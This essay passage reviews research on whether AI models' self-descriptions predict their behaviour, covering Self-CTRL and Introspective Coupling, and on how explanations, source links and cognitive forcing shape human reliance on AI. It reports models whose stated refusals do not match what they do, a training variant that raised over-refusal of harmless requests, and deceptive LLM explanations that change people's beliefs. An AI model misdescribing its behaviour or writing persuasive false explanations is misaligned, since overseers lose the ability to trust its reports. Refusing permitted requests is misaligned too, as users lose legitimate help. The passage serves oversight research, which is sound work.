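Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) made prediction the goal of training in *Self-CTRL*. They asked a model how it handles a class of requests, and separately gave it a request from that class. The model earned a reward if its description fit its response. Training can change the description to fit the behaviour, change the behaviour to fit the description, or do both.

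In the first experiment, a model learned to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. It never saw the bias stated for half of the coins. The researchers then trained it to state biases that matched its own flips for 40 of these coins and tested it on the other ten. The match, measured by R² (1 is perfect), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62, so training the model to match its own flips worked about as well as training it on the right answers.

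The second experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the requests it said it would refuse. The model might say that it wouldn't write anything discriminatory and then write it when asked. Llama was then trained on its own descriptions. To test the result, another model, Gemini, read the descriptions and wrote requests that they implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 92 per cent of these, compared with 36 per cent before training. It still complied with 99 per cent of the requests that its descriptions implied it would accept.

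Pres and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions helped Gemini predict Llama's responses to a fixed set of borderline requests:

gain = (accuracy with description − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Gemini were right 60 per cent of the time without the description and 90 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative gain means that Gemini would have done better without the description.

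| What training changed | Harmful requests that succeeded | Gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | −0.09 |
| Descriptions | A smaller reduction than below | 0.81 |
| Both | 3.5% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour | 0.5% | −0.29 |

Changing the behaviour made the model safest, but its descriptions of that behaviour then misled Gemini more than before. The model also refused 10 per cent of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 1 per cent. Training a model to behave well may not make it describe its behaviour well, or vice versa.

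Without safeguards, this kind of training tends to produce descriptions such as "be safe", which are hard to contradict and useless to an overseer. Pres and colleagues prevented this with structured questions and extra rewards. The training data also has to include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. Rare behaviour may never appear in training, and the researchers didn't test requests designed to expose a false description. They add that the method may discourage strategies that work but are hard to put into words. That could be a serious drawback for a model valued for doing what people can't.

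A description of a model can also go out of date as training changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* tested this by training Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. The training labels described the model's behaviour at the start of training. That behaviour had shifted somewhat by the end, so some labels were no longer correct. In those cases, the model's reports matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for a model that judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63 per cent for one that reported on its refusals.

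This happened only when a penalty kept the model's behaviour close to where it had started. When the researchers deliberately made some labels wrong, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70 per cent of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. When they added other training that changed the behaviour, the reports changed with it. Developers might therefore be able to reuse one set of labels through several rounds of training.

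However, each of these models reported on only one kind of influence. The paper also leaves open whether reports would stay accurate in a model that had learned to deceive, which is the kind of model an overseer would most want accurate reports from.

All three tests measure whether a report predicts behaviour, which isn't the same as describing how the model reached an answer. *Introspective Coupling* offers some evidence on whether reports do the latter. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, changes that affected its answer also tended to affect its report (a correlation of 0.89). The answer and the report probably share some processing, though the researchers call their account of the mechanism incomplete.

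### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An explanation that an overseer can't check is evidence for an answer only if right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 80 per cent of the right ones have a convincing explanation. If only 20 per cent of the wrong ones have one, a convincing explanation raises the chance that an answer is right from 50 to 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of the wrong ones have one too, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

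An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) came very close to the second case. Its 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from an AI called Theta. Nobody told them that Theta was right only half the time. The researchers produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. So the explanations were answer-conditioned, as in ExPO, but their readers had no answer key.

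| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

When Theta gave no sources, participants rated how well it justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

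Without sources, explanations raised the share of questions that participants got right from about 45 to 48 per cent, because participants gained more on questions the AI answered correctly than they lost on those it got wrong. With a more accurate AI, the average benefit would probably have been larger, and the harm from the AI's wrong answers would have been easier to miss.

The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which is why wrong answers were so popular even without an explanation. People would presumably accept fewer wrong answers on familiar topics. But an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer is in much the same position as these participants.

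Contradictions in the explanations helped people reject wrong answers somewhat more often. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it didn't.

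Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a link (2.11 minutes against 1.08). When Theta was wrong, they found the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened a link and 24.2 per cent if they didn't. They chose when to click, so they may have been more careful anyway on the questions where they did. An overseer also can't look up the answer to a question that nobody has answered yet.

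Explanations can do more damage when an AI writes them to deceive. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) found that deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did, and were more persuasive than honest explanations.

### Making people think before they accept advice

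If people accept explanations without examining them, making them think first might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people and a simulated AI. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. The AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the pictures.

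Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI's confidence was low. Others got one of three designs meant to make them think. Depending on the design, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Doctors use similar devices, such as checklists, to avoid hasty diagnoses.

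| Picking the ingredient to replace | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, thinking first more than tripled people's success rate, but people who had no AI still did far better on those questions.

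The overall scores were nearly equal, even though the people made to think did much better on the quarter of the questions where the AI was wrong. They must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. Some of them apparently rejected good advice as well as bad. That trade might be worthwhile for an overseer guarding against a rare disaster, but it probably isn't for someone planning dinner, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

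Participants had to tolerate the delay in the waiting design, and they found the forcing designs more complex. The more people liked a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface based on user preference might therefore pick a less safe one.

None of the three designs asked people to explain anything, so the experiment supports making overseers think but doesn't test self-explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* by having an AI turn its explanations into questions. If someone claimed that a tea cures colds because a person drank it and recovered, such an AI might ask whether the person would have recovered anyway. The 204 participants were better at spotting flawed logic with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback.

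The ordinary explanations in this study were always correct, but people still did better with questions. That fits the advantage students get from working out a reason instead of reading one. However, a helpful question has to direct people to the flaw, and the system that wrote these questions had information about where the flaws were. The experiment doesn't show how people would do if the AI had missed the flaw or deliberately steered them away from it.

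### Later tests with longer answers

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied plans rather than single suggestions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. AI systems increasingly show people plans before carrying out long tasks. Each of 214 participants reviewed five AI plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order.

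One group had to pick out the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and the group that considered changes accepted the most, a statistically significant difference. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

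Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. But in their pairwise tests, neither exercise differed significantly from the control group in accuracy or in acceptance of faulty plans. The results show that looking for assumptions worked better than the what-if exercise, but not that it worked better than doing nothing. Participants rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, so people are again a poor guide to what improves their judgment.

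This only partly replicates the earlier finding. It is also still unclear whether overseers judge an answer better when they must explain it first, because neither Buçinca's experiment nor Ghosh's equalized the time people spent on each answer. If a forced delay works as well as a forced explanation, overseers may need extra time more than prompts to explain.

AI explanations can also aim to make people more skilled, so that they depend less on the AI next time. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved later decisions without the AI more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did, and they didn't make assisted decisions less accurate. Children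 in Siegler's equals-sign experiment also gained from contrasting right and wrong answers. In the 2024 experiment the AI did the explaining, so the contrast itself may be part of what helps.

### What Go and chess players learned from stronger programs

Go and chess players have had much more practice than anyone else at learning from superhuman systems. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. After such programs appeared, professionals began to make better decisions and play new moves more often, and new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

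The timing suggests that players learned from the programs, but it doesn't show how much they understood. A professional who memorizes a program's usual openings will score well when a similar program does the scoring. Even a move no person had played before might have come from a program the player had studied. Still, these players improved without any explanation in words, and they could test an idea by playing it out against the program as often as they liked.

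In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach specific ideas from AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of moves and treated these patterns as concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

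Four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. But the study had few players and compared each only with their own earlier score, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers had also discarded concepts that the other network couldn't learn. The study therefore suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but it doesn't show how many of them can be taught.

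The grandmasters' task resembled the one Siegler gave his five-year-olds. The grandmasters knew, or had very good reason to believe, that AlphaZero's move was strong, and they had to work out why. They learned to find the moves AlphaZero would choose, but an overseer has to notice when the system has chosen badly. Lessons in which every move is taken to be correct give her no practice at that.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

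*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis written in 2025 and posted in August 2026, gave people mistakes to correct. Participants had to learn how two simulated robots would move around a grid. One was a taxi that lost points for driving through mud and gained them at recharging stations. The other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Participants had to infer these rules from demonstrations.

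Between demonstrations, a control group predicted the robot's route on a new grid. A second group did the same and explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards and was asked to take another a day or so later.

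The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. Neither explaining nor correcting mistakes significantly improved people's predictions on either test. Between the two tests, the average score rose in both explaining groups and fell in the control group, and the thesis concludes that the methods improve retention. But these differences could easily be due to chance, since only 39 people took part and 30 returned, including eight from the group that explained their predictions.

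Some participants wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so asking people to explain doesn't guarantee that they think. Those who weighed what the robot would lose and gain, for example by working out whether a detour to recharge was worthwhile, generally predicted better than those who copied the demonstrations. But as with the better physics students, people who understood more may simply have had better reasons to give.

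### Different help for novices and experts

If expertise reversal applies to overseers, novices should study the model's solution step by step, and experts should commit to their own answer before seeing the model's. None of these experiments tested both methods with both novices and experts.

A few results bear indirectly on the question. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of people who found the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoyed it more, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. Only the first increase was statistically significant. However, the groups were divided by motivation, and people who enjoy effortful thinking may still know nothing about nutrition.

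In Ghosh's study, people who used generative AI more were less likely to change their opinion of a plan after the exercises. They may have judged it well the first time, or they may have been less likely to break a habit. Either way, experience with AI tools isn't the same as knowledge of the subject. The robot thesis suggests, but doesn't test, showing mistakes to people familiar with robots and only correct demonstrations to novices. The suggestion is based on the finding that, in mathematics, stronger students tend to gain more from erroneous examples.

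Oversight also has a problem that classrooms don't, because the model under review may write the worked solution, and the overseers who most need that solution are the least able to see when it is wrong. The people who accepted more of Theta's wrong answers after reading its explanations were novices receiving this kind of help. It would probably be safer to teach novices from solved problems with known answers before they see the model's work, and to include plausible mistakes among the examples.

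Committing to an answer first protects an expert overseer from being led by the model, but if the model is usually better than she is, most disagreements will come from her own mistakes. She needs a way to tell which disagreements deserve a closer look. Buçinca's participants faced this problem to a lesser degree, because nearly half of them would have been right without the AI on the questions where it failed.

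An experiment could separate these possibilities using first-year and final-year medical students and an AI that diagnoses better than either group. The researchers would choose past cases whose diagnosis later tests had settled, including some that the AI got wrong. Before judging the AI's answer, each student would either study solved cases, read the AI's explanation, write an explanation of the AI's answer, or write their own diagnosis, with the same time per case. If students' learning is a good guide to oversight, first-years should catch the most errors after studying solved cases, and final-years after writing their own diagnosis. The researchers would also need to count the correct diagnoses that each group rejected, since a student who rejected everything would catch every error.
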